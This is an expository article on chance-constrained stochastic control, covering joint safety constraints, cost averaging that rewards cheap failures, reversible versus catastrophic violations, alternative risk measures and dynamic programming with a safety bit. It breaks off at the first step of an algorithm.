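# Chance-constrained stochastic control and the incentive to accept unsafe trajectories

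## Controlling an uncertain system under a probabilistic safety requirement

Chance-constrained stochastic control is the branch of control theory that deals with systems whose response to commands is partly random. An engineer looks for a rule that minimizes the average of some quantity, such as fuel use, while keeping the probability of a safe outcome above a level chosen beforehand. This safety requirement, called the chance constraint, allows some outcomes to be unsafe. Space mission planners and mobile robot designers use such constraints. The same mathematics appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns its rule by trial and error.

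### The parts of a control problem

In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot that has to cross a square floor, ten units on a side, and reach a target area without touching an unsafe area on the way. The robot has 15 time steps. At each step the controller chooses a heading and a speed between 0 and 3. The aim is to use little battery power, measured by the sum of the chosen speeds.

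The robot's position is its *state*. Speed and heading together form the *action*. The robot does not go quite where the controller sends it: the heading comes out wrong by a random angle with a standard deviation of just under six degrees, and a random push shifts the robot by a further 0.16 units or so in each direction. These random influences are the *disturbance*. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, give the form in which control engineers usually write the link between them. With $x_k$ for the state at step $k$, $u_k$ for the action and $w_k$ for the disturbance, it reads

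$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

A model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if it gives the probabilities of the next state and those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The delivery robot fits this definition because someone who knows where it is now and what action the controller has just chosen can predict its next position as well as someone who has watched it from the start.

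A *policy* is the rule by which the controller picks an action from what it has observed. Unlike a route, it also specifies actions for positions the robot was never meant to reach, such as one it is pushed into. A policy may depend on the whole history, and it may include a random draw. A *run* or *trajectory* is one realised sequence of states and actions, from the start of the task to its end. The same policy from the same starting point produces a different run each time because the disturbances vary.

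Each step has a *stage cost*, here the speed, and the final state may have a *terminal cost*. The cost of a run is the sum of these. Because this sum varies from run to run, the designer minimises the *expected cost*, which is the probability-weighted average over all possible runs. With this objective alone, the best choice for the delivery robot is never to move, because it then uses no battery, so the designer needs the constraint to make it deliver.

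### Safety as a property of the whole run

The *safe set*, written $\mathcal{S}$ below, contains the states in which the system must stay. A run is safe if it never leaves them. The *joint chance constraint* is the requirement that the whole run be safe with at least a chosen probability $\alpha$ (alpha):

$$P(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N \in \mathcal{S}) \ge \alpha,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps. The remainder, $1-\alpha$, is the failure allowance. Schmid and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6 for the robot, so that up to 40% of deliveries may fail. Hardly any operator would accept that figure, though it does make the failures easy to see in a plot. In Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under Chance Constraints via Set Erosion*, the example of a usual allowance is one run in ten thousand.

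The delivery robot must reach the target area and stay out of the unsafe area, which control theorists call a *reach-avoid task*. The same constraint covers both conditions if the safe set shrinks to the target area at the last step. A run then fails if the robot enters the unsafe area or is outside the target area when time runs out. Schmid and colleagues also check the straight line between consecutive positions, so a run that cuts a corner of the unsafe area between two steps doesn't count as safe.

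A designer could instead limit the risk at each time step separately. This *per-step* (or stage-wise) constraint guarantees much less than the same limit applied to the whole run. If a policy has a 1% risk of being outside the safe set at each of 50 steps, and the violations are independent, the share of runs that stay safe throughout is $0.99^{50}$, about 60.5%. About 40 missions in 100 would therefore fail, although someone who reads "99% safe" on the specification might expect only one.

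In real systems, violations at different steps are rarely independent. A building that is too warm at two o'clock will probably still be too warm at three. If the same 1% of runs violates the limit at every step, 99% of runs are safe. If no run violates the limit more than once, the risks add up over the 50 steps and only 50% of runs are safe. An operator who knows only that the per-step risk is 1% can therefore conclude only that between 50% and 99% of runs are safe.

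A designer can force a whole-run guarantee out of per-step limits by planning for the unfavourable end of that range. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, derive the per-step safety level $s$ that suffices whatever the dependence between steps:

$$s \ge \frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

For 50 steps and a whole-run level of 99%, this gives 99.98% per step, a risk of one in five thousand. This limit can be too cautious. If the violations cluster in the same runs, the system would fail fifty times less often than its designer was willing to accept, and it would probably take longer routes or use more fuel as a result. As the mission gets longer, the per-step limit comes closer to forbidding violations altogether.

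Per-step limits are still used because they are easier to compute with and may be the only option for a system that runs indefinitely. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, point out that under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so no policy can meet a joint constraint that requires a positive probability of safety over an endless run. They argue that for a task with an end, a guarantee on the whole run is generally more meaningful than per-step limits.

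Some authors use "joint chance constraint" for several limits at a single time step, others for the whole run, and others for the short window over which a controller plans ahead. Wang and Gros avoid the phrase in their 2022 paper for this reason. From here on, it means a constraint over the whole run.

The probability $\alpha$ is also guaranteed only at the start of a mission. Partway through, bad luck may have left the robot in a state from which its chance of finishing safely is well below $\alpha$, without the policy violating the requirement. Wang and Gros prove in the 2021 paper that the remaining probability of a safe finish, averaged over all runs with those that have already failed counted as zero, stays equal to its initial value. Over a long series of missions, at least a share $\alpha$ will end safely, but the operator of a single mission has no such assurance at the halfway point.

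### Why designers gave up on the worst case

The older and stricter alternative is *robust control*, in which the designer chooses the policy that performs best against the worst possible disturbances. This works if the disturbances have a known upper bound, but engineers very often model them with the normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has none. On the delivery floor, a push large enough to throw the robot from its starting corner straight into the unsafe area has a tiny but nonzero probability. No policy keeps every conceivable run safe, so the worst-case problem has no solution. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) gives this problem with unbounded noise as one reason to accept a stated probability of failure instead. It also notes that exact worst-case policies are often intractable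 to compute, and that the usual approximations make them overcautious.

An engineer can cut the distribution off at, say, four standard deviations, which limits the push on the robot to about 0.63 units in any one direction. The policy must then never aim for a point closer than that to the unsafe area, although a push that large towards it occurs only about once in 30,000 steps. Whether this margin is sensible depends on how much harm a collision would do. The worst-case method cannot weigh that harm against the probability of a collision, because it ignores how likely each disturbance is.

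Chance constraints began in the oil business as an alternative to planning for the worst case. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the first model in this work for Standard Oil of New Jersey was a game against nature, in which the company prepared for the most harmful weather the rules allowed. They found the "clairvoyant malevolence" of this opponent a poor description of weather. The company's policy was also to meet all demand, which its resources would make impossible in some winters. It had already fallen short several times, and the crisis had required extraordinary measures outside its control. The researchers therefore rewrote the policy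 as a requirement to meet demand with a specified high probability.

In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) turned the idea into a general method for planning over time under uncertainty. The planner first finds the best probability distributions for the quantities under their control, then approximates them with decision rules of a prescribed form. In *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, Miller and Wagner (1965) studied the case where one probability applies to meeting several requirements at once. They showed that, under certain restrictions, the planner can replace the random problem with a deterministic nonlinear one.

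Space engineers use chance constraints to plan missions. In *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram modelled a Mars rover mission as four successive decisions, from atmospheric entry to the drive across the surface. They sought to minimise driving while keeping the probability of losing the mission below a bound set by the user. More recent work plans paths for spacecraft with weak but long-burning engines. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of requiring a spacecraft to avoid an obstacle with probability above 99.9%. *MASTO* (2026), which plans flights on which the engine may fail to fire when it should, places chance constraints on thrust and on entry into a forbidden zone. It applies them at each time step, so the earlier calculation for 50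 steps is relevant here too.

In heating and cooling a building, the safe set may be a range of comfortable room temperatures, and the quantity to minimize may be energy use. Schmid and colleagues mention medical devices that must sustain a vital function despite differences between patients. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes treatment planning in which a program picks drug doses or ventilator settings under a cap on the probability of death. The same formula covers all these applications, although leaving the safe set may mean an uncomfortable room in one and a patient's death in another.

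### The standard problem and the price of safety

With all the parts in place, the problem that Schmid and colleagues take as the usual formulation is the following. Over all policies $\pi$,

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^{\pi}(x_0,\dots,x_N \in \mathcal{S}) \ge \alpha,$$

where $C$ is the cost of one run:

$$C = c_0(x_0,u_0) + c_1(x_1,u_1) + \dots + c_{N-1}(x_{N-1},u_{N-1}) + c_N(x_N).$$

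Here $c_k$ is the stage cost at step $k$, $c_N$ is the terminal cost, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. The superscript $\pi$ indicates that both the expected value and the probability depend on the policy. The *standard problem* is to find the policy with the lowest expected cost among all policies that complete the task safely in at least a share $\alpha$ of runs.

The chance-constrained problem is closely related to the *constrained MDP*, a Markov decision process in which the designer minimises the expected total of one quantity while limiting the expected total of another. A treatment program, for example, might minimise the expected length of a hospital stay with a cap on the expected total dose. The joint chance constraint does not quite have this form, because safety over a run is not a sum of contributions from single steps. Ono, Pavone and colleagues observe in *Chance-Constrained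 Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* that methods that rely on such sums cannot handle the constraint directly. Adding one bit of memory to record whether the run has already left the safe set is enough to put the constraint in this form.

The main tool for constrained problems is the *multiplier*, written $\lambda$ (lambda). It replaces the hard requirement with a price, so that the designer minimises a single quantity:

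$$\text{expected cost} + \lambda \times \bigl(\alpha - \text{probability of a safe run}\bigr).$$

A policy is penalized if its probability of safety is below $\alpha$ and rewarded if it is above. The right value of $\lambda$ follows from $\alpha$, as a small invented example shows. Suppose the robot has only two policies. The short route has an expected cost of 10 and is safe in 50% of runs, while the detour has an expected cost of 16 and is safe in 90%. If the requirement is 60%, the short route fails it and the detour is safer than necessary. The solution with the lowest expected cost is a *mixed policy*, which chooses one of the two at random before each run and follows it throughout. Choosing the detour with probability 1/4 gives exactly 60% safety at an expected cost of 11.5.

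Switching from the short route to the detour raises the probability of safety by 40 percentage points and the expected cost by 6, so the multiplier at which the two policies score the same is 6 divided by 0.4, or 15 per unit of probability. Both then score 11.5. The short route is better at any lower multiplier, and the detour is better at any higher one. Raising the safety requirement from 60% to 61% would therefore add 0.15 to the expected cost. Kushwaha and colleagues likewise interpret the multiplier as the price of violating a constraint, with a high value meaning that the controller gives up a lot of performance for a little more safety.

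A penalty for failure that a designer picks by feel isn't tied to a specific limit on the probability of failure. Tech Briefs, reporting on a simulation of Mars landings over real terrain data, notes that the penalties common in earlier methods make a policy more cautious but cannot explicitly bound the probability of losing the mission.

In the standard problem, then, the constraint is about how often runs fail. The objective is about cost, and the average in it runs over every run, safe or not. Splitting that average in two makes this visible:

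$$\text{expected cost} = P(\text{safe}) \times \text{average cost of safe runs} + P(\text{unsafe}) \times \text{average cost of unsafe runs}.$$

The constraint sets a minimum for $P(\text{safe})$ but does not restrict the average cost of either safe or unsafe runs. The general problem in the 1972 account by Charnes and colleagues already minimises an expectation over all outcomes, including those that violate the constraint. Patil and colleagues stop counting costs when a run leaves the safe set, because they consider later costs to be of no interest, but the costs up to that point still enter the average. In their 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues describe averaging over safe and unsafe runs together as common practice. Under this practice, a robot's battery use counts in the same way whether or not it reaches its customer, so an optimiser can favour failures with low cost.

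## Deciding whether a violation is reversible or catastrophic

An incentive to accept failures that improve the control objective is harmless in some systems and absurd in others. Schmid and colleagues (2026) contrast a building with an airline. If a room reaches 26 °C on a summer day instead of the nominal 23 °C, the occupants are slightly less comfortable and the cooling can bring the temperature back down. If an airline plans its routes for minimum fuel and an aircraft crashes, the fuel cost of that flight is irrelevant to the airline's operating profit.

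Invented figures show how the standard problem treats reversible and catastrophic violations. Suppose cooling costs €10 on a day when the room stays at 23 °C and €7 on a day when the controller lets it drift to 26 °C. If the owner tolerates one warm day in ten, the average daily bill is €9.70. The owner saves 30 cents a day in exchange for discomfort they have agreed to. Now suppose a flight burns 10 tonnes of fuel, or 5 if the aircraft crashes halfway. At a crash probability of one in ten thousand, the expected fuel use is half a kilogram lower than for a flight that never crashes. The difference is tiny, but it favors the more dangerous of two otherwise similar routes, because the one more likely to end in a crash has the lower expected fuel use.

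The formula is the same whether a violation is reversible or catastrophic, so the designer has to decide which kind the system can suffer before choosing an objective.

### Four questions about a violation

The first question is whether the system can return to the safe set. A chiller can cool an overheated room within hours, but nothing can return a wrecked aircraft to safe flight. The size of the deviation isn't enough to answer this question. An office that is three degrees too warm recovers by evening, but the same rise in a refrigerator can permanently spoil the vaccines stored there.

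A task may continue after a violation, as when an overheated room still needs cooling, or it may end there, even if nothing terrible has happened. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld) describes a traveller who remembers only on the day of a concert in another city that they hold an expensive ticket for it. A business jet costs a great deal but almost guarantees arrival in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but a traveller who misses a connection also misses the concert. The missed connection leads to a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach, though the traveller has lost no more than the price of a ticket.

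It also matters whether anyone still cares what the failed run cost. Somebody pays the cooling bill even if the room was uncomfortable, so an unsafe day belongs in the average. Schmid and colleagues regard the battery use of a crashed quadcopter as irrelevant, though one could object that its owner still paid for the electricity. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) imagine a government agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover whatever its operation may cost, including fuel, time, wear and crashes. By that reckoning, the energy used in a failed run counts, but the repair bill is far larger. The standard problem goes wrong for the quadcopter because it counts the small saving on electricity and omits the loss of the machine.

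The last question is whether the harm grows with the depth and duration of the violation. An afternoon at 29 °C is worse than half an hour at 24 °C, but depth and duration matter little in a mid-air collision. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but unsuitable where a designer has to weigh a range of outcomes, because the constraint doesn't account for how bad the outcomes beyond the limit are.

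| Violation | Can the system return? | Does the task continue? | Does the cost of the run still matter? | Does the harm grow with depth and duration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room at 26 °C instead of 23 °C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traveller misses the concert | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fish stock falls too low to recover | No | Yes, boats can keep fishing | Yes | Hardly, the stock is lost anyway |
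| Aircraft crashes | No | No | No | No |

The room and the aircraft are easy to classify because, for each, all the answers lead to the same classification. The two cases between them need more care, and the fish stock shows what can happen when a designer uses the standard problem for an irreversible loss.

### What a run costs after it has failed

Whether a violation is reversible or catastrophic determines how to account for cost after it occurs. For example, a delivery robot might need 30 units of battery for a complete delivery and touch the unsafe area after using 10.

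In the standard problem, cost keeps accruing after a violation. The run costs 30 if the robot drives on to its customer and 10 if it parks on the spot. The delivery has already failed under the constraint, so the optimal controller parks. This way of counting cost suits a building, where the owner still pays for every hour after the temperature limit is broken.

The second option is to stop counting costs at the violation, as Patil and colleagues do. The run's cost is then 10 whatever the robot does next. If costs are never negative, a failed run never has a higher cost under this rule than under the first, and an early failure has a lower cost than a late one. Stopping the count may therefore strengthen the incentive to fail. The effect reverses if the controller is collecting something valuable, such as fish, because a failed run forfeits everything it could still have gained. The controller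 then has a reason to delay failure.

A designer can also add a penalty for failure. With a penalty of 50, the robot's failed run has a total cost of 60, so failing is no longer the lower-cost option. Kolobov and colleagues use this method for the concert, setting the penalty to the price of the ticket. The traveller can give up and pay it as soon as the expected cost of getting there reaches that price. Deliberate failure is then sensible, because attending the concert is worth no more than the ticket price. The method requires that someone can put a price on the failure, so Kolobov and colleagues exclude a climb of Mount Everest, where the loss is a human life.

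The penalty may apply once per run or at every unsafe step. This choice changes what the controller does after a violation.

### After the first violation

Once a run has left the safe set, no later action can make it count as safe, so the joint chance constraint no longer restricts the controller during that run. An optimal controller must track whether a violation has occurred, and after one it minimises only the remaining cost.

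Suppose an office must stay at or below 23 °C all day on 90% of days. If it reaches 23.1 °C at nine in the morning, that day already counts as a violation, however hot the room gets afterwards. The cheapest option is then to switch the cooling off until the evening, even if the room climbs to 30 °C. Ignoring everything after the first violation does no harm when the violation is an aircraft crash, because there is nothing left to control.

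The standard problem thus combines a cost average that suits the office with a yes-or-no constraint that suits the aircraft. The average includes failed runs, which makes it misleading for the aircraft, and the constraint gives the office controller no incentive to correct a violation. Schmid and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the problem is tailored to tasks that restart from the same state after each run, repeat indefinitely, and have a constraint that becomes redundant once a run has violated it. They call the resulting policies controversial for many other applications.

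Schmid and colleagues show the effect with a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed for 20 steps and should stay out of a restricted area. Its cost at each step is the square of its distance from the centre of the map. They tuned two controllers so that 90% of runs were safe. One solves the standard problem and incurs a single penalty of 12,645, the multiplier, when a run becomes unsafe. The other follows the method of Ono and colleagues and incurs a penalty of 8,205 for every step in the restricted area.

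With the repeated penalty, a vehicle that strays into the area leaves as fast as it can. With the single penalty, it continues through the area, because the penalty has already been incurred and only the distance to the centre still affects the cost. The single penalty gave a lower average cost over 150 simulated runs, 7,260 against 7,580. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the area represents. If it is a street where the vehicle's noise disturbs residents, every further step does harm, and the 4% reduction in cost comes from disturbing them for longer. If it is a field with an alarm that goes off at the first intrusion, leaving quickly does not reduce the harm.

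### A fishery that both controllers empty

A repeated penalty can bring a system back to safety only if the system can still recover. In the fishery that Schmid and colleagues simulated in the same paper, recovery can become almost impossible. The state is the biomass of fish in a reservoir with a limit of 40 units. At each step, an average of 20% of the fish die naturally, young fish join the stock, and boats take their catch. All three amounts are partly random. The supply of young fish drops rapidly when the stock is small, which creates a tipping point. In simulations, a stock below 13 units had almost no chance of recovering, even if fishing stopped.

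The controller chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1 at each of 100 steps. It must maximize the catch while keeping at least a 0.75 probability that the stock never falls below 13 units, so the stock may collapse in up to a quarter of runs. Schmid and colleagues again compared the single penalty with the repeated one. At the same 75% safety, the average catch was 130.13 units with the single penalty and 121.69 with the repeated one.

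The extra 7% comes from when the controller fishes. With the single charge, it fishes harder early on. If the stock then falls dangerously low, the run is probably already lost. The charge for a lost run is the same whether the last fish die naturally or are caught, so the controller tries to catch whatever remains.

Because the stock will not recover, the repeated charge penalizes an early collapse much more than a late one. A collapse at step 20 brings a charge at each of the roughly 80 steps that follow, while a collapse at step 99 brings only one or two. The controller therefore preserves the stock for most of the period and then drives it to collapse near the end. The repeated charge gave the controller an incentive to move the vehicle out of the restricted area, but it only delays the collapse of the fish stock.

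Both results depend on an objective that counts only fish caught within the 100 steps. It gives no value to a healthy stock at step 100, so near the end every fish left in the water is a missed catch. That might be acceptable if someone restocked the reservoir after each run. But a real fishery does not restart, so a designer who wants it to outlast the planning period would at least have to give the remaining fish a value in the terminal cost.

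Ono and colleagues' original method would not have produced a policy for this fishery. It limits the sum of the risks at the individual steps, and a single collapse halfway through adds to that sum at each of the following 50 steps. The total therefore exceeds the 25% limit even for policies that meet the actual requirement. To get a comparison, Schmid and colleagues kept the repeated penalty for a collapse but measured safety over whole runs.

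### Constraints that still work after a violation

For a reversible violation, the designer needs a constraint that gives the controller an incentive to return to the safe set and to stay close to it in the meantime. The constraint can limit how often violations occur, how large they are on average, or how bad the worst cases are. A hypothetical office shows how these options differ. It is occupied for ten hours a day and has a temperature limit of 23 °C. Four controllers each exceed that limit on 10% of days, so all four meet a joint chance constraint of 90% per day. The table gives the excess in kelvin-hours (K·h), which are degrees above the limit multiplied by hours.

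| Controller | On the days with a violation | Share of hours above the limit | Expected excess per day | Mean excess on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and mild | 1 hour at 24 °C | 1% | 0.1 K·h | 1 K·h |
| Long and mild | 8 hours at 24 °C | 8% | 0.8 K·h | 8 K·h |
| Brief and hot | 1 hour at 26 °C | 1% | 0.3 K·h | 3 K·h |
| Rarely severe | 1 hour at 24 °C on nine such days in ten, 7 hours at 26 °C on the tenth | 1.6% | 0.3 K·h | 5 K·h |

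**The average number of violations.** Let $v_k$ be 1 if the state is outside the safe set at step $k$ and 0 otherwise. The constraint is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}[v_1+v_2+\dots+v_N]\le\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the permitted share of steps. A limit of 5% admits the brief and mild controller and excludes the long and mild one, although both break the temperature limit on equally many days. A violation at nine in the morning doesn't void this constraint, because every further hour above 23 °C still counts.

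*Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Shi, Salzmann and Jones, 2024) applies a long-run version of this limit to heating. Its controller uses model predictive control, which at every step plans some hours ahead but carries out only the first action. The controller keeps a running account of violations. With a limit of 5%, which a European standard suggests, one violation cancels the credit from 19 comfortable steps. As the credit shrinks, the controller plans with a wider safety margin, and when none is left a conventional backup controller takes over. In three simulated buildings and an occupied campus building, this method used 11% to 30% less energy than the default controllers. The 5% limit needed only 3% to 5% more energy than looser limits and had 40% to 80% fewer violations.

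The proof that the long-run average stays within the limit depends on the assumption that, if the backup controller runs for long enough, the share of violations during that time is no higher than the limit. This assumption expresses mathematically whether the system can return to the safe set. Heating systems usually satisfy it. For a fish stock below 13 units, no such backup exists, because even without fishing nearly every later step would be another violation.

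**The expected excess.** A limit on the number of violations ignores their depth, so it rates the brief and mild controller and the brief and hot one the same. If $z$ is the amount by which the temperature exceeds its limit, negative when it is below, the designer can instead require

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)]\le\beta.$$

In the table, a limit of 0.2 K·h per day admits the brief and mild controller and excludes the brief and hot one. *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (2009) explains why this requirement is called an *integrated chance constraint*. The expected excess equals

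$$\int_0^\infty P(z>s)\,ds,$$

so it adds up the probabilities of exceeding the limit by more than any given amount $s$. An ordinary chance constraint uses only the probability at $s=0$. The paper also proves that, for linear systems with suitable constraints, the average of two acceptable controller settings is itself acceptable. This property, convexity, makes the best setting much easier to compute, and ordinary chance constraints often lack it.

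Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let residents or building managers set such a limit directly. After every 15-minute step, their controller compares the measured kelvin-hours with the budget. It relaxes the temperature bounds for the next plan if some of the budget is left, and removes this relaxation if the budget has been exceeded. In one simulated house, a budget of 0.005 K·h per step, an average of 0.02 K outside the bounds, cut energy use by 31.9% compared with the default controller and also reduced violations. A budget ten times as large raised the saving only to 35.7%. In three six-day tests in an occupied Swiss home, the controller kept the average violation near or below the chosen budget.

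This controller uses up its violation budget by design. With a budget of 0.05 K·h per step, the simulated house averaged 0.0496. In a delivery robot, the same behavior means abandoned parcels, but here the residents have chosen how much cold they will accept in return for a lower bill.

**Conditional value-at-risk.** An average can still hide rare extremes. The brief and hot controller and the rarely severe one have the same expected excess, but once in a hundred days the latter leaves people at 26 °C for seven hours. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst tail. Let $Z$ be the excess over a whole day and $q$ the share of days that make up the tail. Majumdar and Pavone's definition is equivalent to

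$$\mathrm{VaR}_q(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z>z)\le q\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z)=\frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathrm{VaR}_s(Z)\,ds.$$

The value-at-risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_q$, is the level that the excess passes on at most a share $q$ of days. Over the worst 5% of days, the CVaR is 3 K·h for the brief and hot controller and 5 K·h for the rarely severe one, so a limit of 4 K·h admits only the brief and hot controller. The designer has to choose $q$ with care, because over the worst 10% of days both controllers have a CVaR of 3 K·h.

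Majumdar and Pavone give a more drastic example. The first controller costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At $q=0.3$, the value-at-risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises it accepts a 20% chance of a ten-billion cost to save 0.01. The CVaR is about 2.7 for the first controller and nearly seven billion for the second. A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on value-at-risk, so it also ignores how far costs exceed the threshold.

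CVaR adds little when the constrained quantity is normally distributed. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026) notes that CVaR and chance constraints then both limit the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, with different multiples. For a 5% tail, the multiple is about 2.06 for CVaR and 1.64 for the chance constraint, so limiting the CVaR has the same effect as lowering the permitted violation probability from 5% to about 2%. The depth of a violation adds information only if the mean and standard deviation don't already determine the distribution's tail.

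Evaluating risk over a whole run can also produce contradictory conclusions. Majumdar and Pavone construct a case in which a plan's CVaR is too high at the start but acceptable in every state the system can reach one step later. Assessing the risk step by step and nesting the results avoids the contradiction, but the nested figure is harder to interpret than a mean over the worst 5% of days. Arastou, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario-Based Approach for Stochastic Economic Model Predictive Control*, use the simpler measure, which they call expected shortfall. They estimate it from sampled scenarios and use it to limit risk in a water distribution network while minimising average economic cost.

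### Caps, forgetting and a current robot planner

Averaging over time also has a weakness, because a controller can use past compliance to offset later violations. With a 5% limit on violations, a building that has stayed within its temperature range for 95 days could stay outside it for the next five. A budget in kelvin-hours also allows concentrated violations, because an average of 0.08 K outside the bounds may mean a barely noticeable deviation all the time or 8 K for 1% of the time.

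Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation*, deal with both problems. They measure each violation with a loss function, which may simply count violations or measure the excess. They limit the running average of this loss and set a separate hard cap on the loss at any single step. The designer can also give less weight to older violations and older good behaviour. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 per hour, an hour from four days ago counts less than 40% as much as the present one. If the average rises above its limit, it must return with probability one. Like robust control, their method needs bounded disturbances.

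Designers also use the yes-or-no constraint for violations that they consider tolerable. In *CC-VPSTO*, Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025) plan movements for a robot arm that has to cross a conveyor belt while a box moves unpredictably along it. They want the arm to be quick and describe violations as "undesirable but not catastrophic". For each simulated future, the planner checks only whether the worst violation over the whole movement is above zero, so a light touch counts the same as a full collision. The share of futures with a violation must stay below a threshold.

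Repeated planning solves part of the problem with void constraints. Each new plan has to satisfy the constraint from the arm's present position, so the planner must still avoid the box even if the arm touched it a moment ago. However, the threshold applies to each plan separately, so it provides little guarantee about the risk over a whole shift at the conveyor belt.

Brudermüller and colleagues show that applying CVaR to the yes-or-no outcome only lowers the permitted probability. With a tail of 5% and a CVaR limit of 0.4, at most 2% of futures may contain a violation. The designer would have to apply CVaR to the depth of the violation to distinguish a touch from a collision. They warn that the additional caution can make a robot needlessly slow where the risk is minor. That may well be right for a soft box on a conveyor belt, but it is a poor reason to forgo the caution where a person's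 hand could be in the way.

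## Solving the standard problem

The goal is to find the lowest-cost policy that keeps a share $\alpha$ of runs safe. A policy assigns an action to every state at every step, so there are usually too many policies to check one by one. In 2023, Schmid and colleagues published a method for tasks with a fixed end that needs no conservative approximation of the constraint. The engineer sets a weight $\lambda$ on safety, computes the best policy for that weight, and adjusts the weight until the policy is safe often enough.

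### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

The usual way to compute a policy for a Markov decision process is *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end of the task. For every state at the last decision, the computer picks the action with the lowest expected cost. One step earlier, it adds each action's immediate cost to the expected cost of continuing optimally afterwards, and picks the action with the lowest total. It repeats this until it reaches the start, which gives the best action for every state and step without listing every possible run.

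This works only if the state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. If only battery use counts, the delivery robot's position is enough. Now suppose safety also counts, and the robot stands on the same spot at step 10 in two runs, but in one of them it touched the unsafe area at step 4. In the run that stayed safe, a careful route to the customer that uses more battery may still be worth taking. The other run has already failed, so the careful route has no benefit there. The best action can therefore differ even though the position is the same.

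A computer can find the safest policy by working backwards, because a failed run is worth zero whatever happens next. Combining safety with cost is harder because a failed run keeps incurring costs, and the lowest-cost way to finish it may have nothing to do with staying safe.

An engineer could store the whole history in the state, but the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. A grid of 50 by 50 positions has 2,500 states, more than six million pairs of successive positions and more than 15 billion triples. In 2022, Wang and Gros found an exact method that avoids storing the history by adding a function to the state, though they acknowledge that this makes the computation significantly harder.

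### One bit of memory

Only one fact about the past matters for the constraint: whether the run has been safe so far. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a binary state $b_k$. It starts at 1 if the initial state is safe, and then follows the rule

$$b_{k+1}=\begin{cases} b_k & \text{if } x_{k+1}\in\mathcal{S},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Once $b_k$ is 0, it stays 0. At the end, $b_N$ is 1 for safe runs and 0 for all others, so its expected value is the probability of a safe run. Adding $b_k$ to the state increases the grid from 2,500 states to at most 5,000.

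In the priced objective, expected cost plus $\lambda(\alpha-P(\text{safe}))$, the term $\lambda\alpha$ is the same for every policy, so the computer can leave it out. What remains is a reward of $\lambda$ for finishing with $b_N=1$, which depends only on the final state. Dynamic programming then works again:

$$J_N(x,b)=c_N(x)-\lambda b,$$

$$J_k(x,b)=\min_{u}\Bigl\{c_k(x,u)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[J_{k+1}(x_{k+1},b_{k+1})\,\big|\,x_k=x,\,b_k=b,\,u_k=u\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

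Here $J_k(x,b)$ is the lowest expected remaining cost from state $x$, minus the expected reward for a safe finish.

In this example, the robot has one decision left, there is no terminal cost, and $\lambda=15$. A quick approach to the customer costs 1 and ends safely with probability 0.8, while a careful one costs 3 and ends safely with probability 0.95. If the run has been safe so far, the quick approach scores $1-0.8\times15=-11$ and the careful one scores $3-0.95\times15=-11.25$, so the robot chooses the careful approach, which has the lower score. If a violation has already occurred, the scores are 1 and 3, so the robot chooses the quick approach. One step earlier, the computer uses $-11.25$ as the value of arriving at this spot after a safe run and 1 as the value of arriving there after a violation.

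For $b=0$, the calculation does not depend on the price, so the computer needs to work out this half of the policy only once. For each new price, it repeats the calculation only in states where the run is still safe.

The extra state can take other forms. If a violation ends the task, as a crash does, a single "failed" state that the system can never leave serves the same purpose (Schmid and colleagues, 2026). For a reach-avoid task, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) uses three values: 0 for a failed run, 1 for a run still under way and 2 for a run that has reached its target. In this version, reaching the target counts as a success whatever happens afterwards.

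### Finding the right price

The recursion gives the best policy for a given $\lambda$, but the designer specifies $\alpha$. The algorithm of Schmid and colleagues uses the recursion to compute a policy for that $\alpha$ in five steps.

1. Compute the safest policy, ignoring cost. If even this policy is safe in less than a share $\alpha$ of runs, the problem has no solution.
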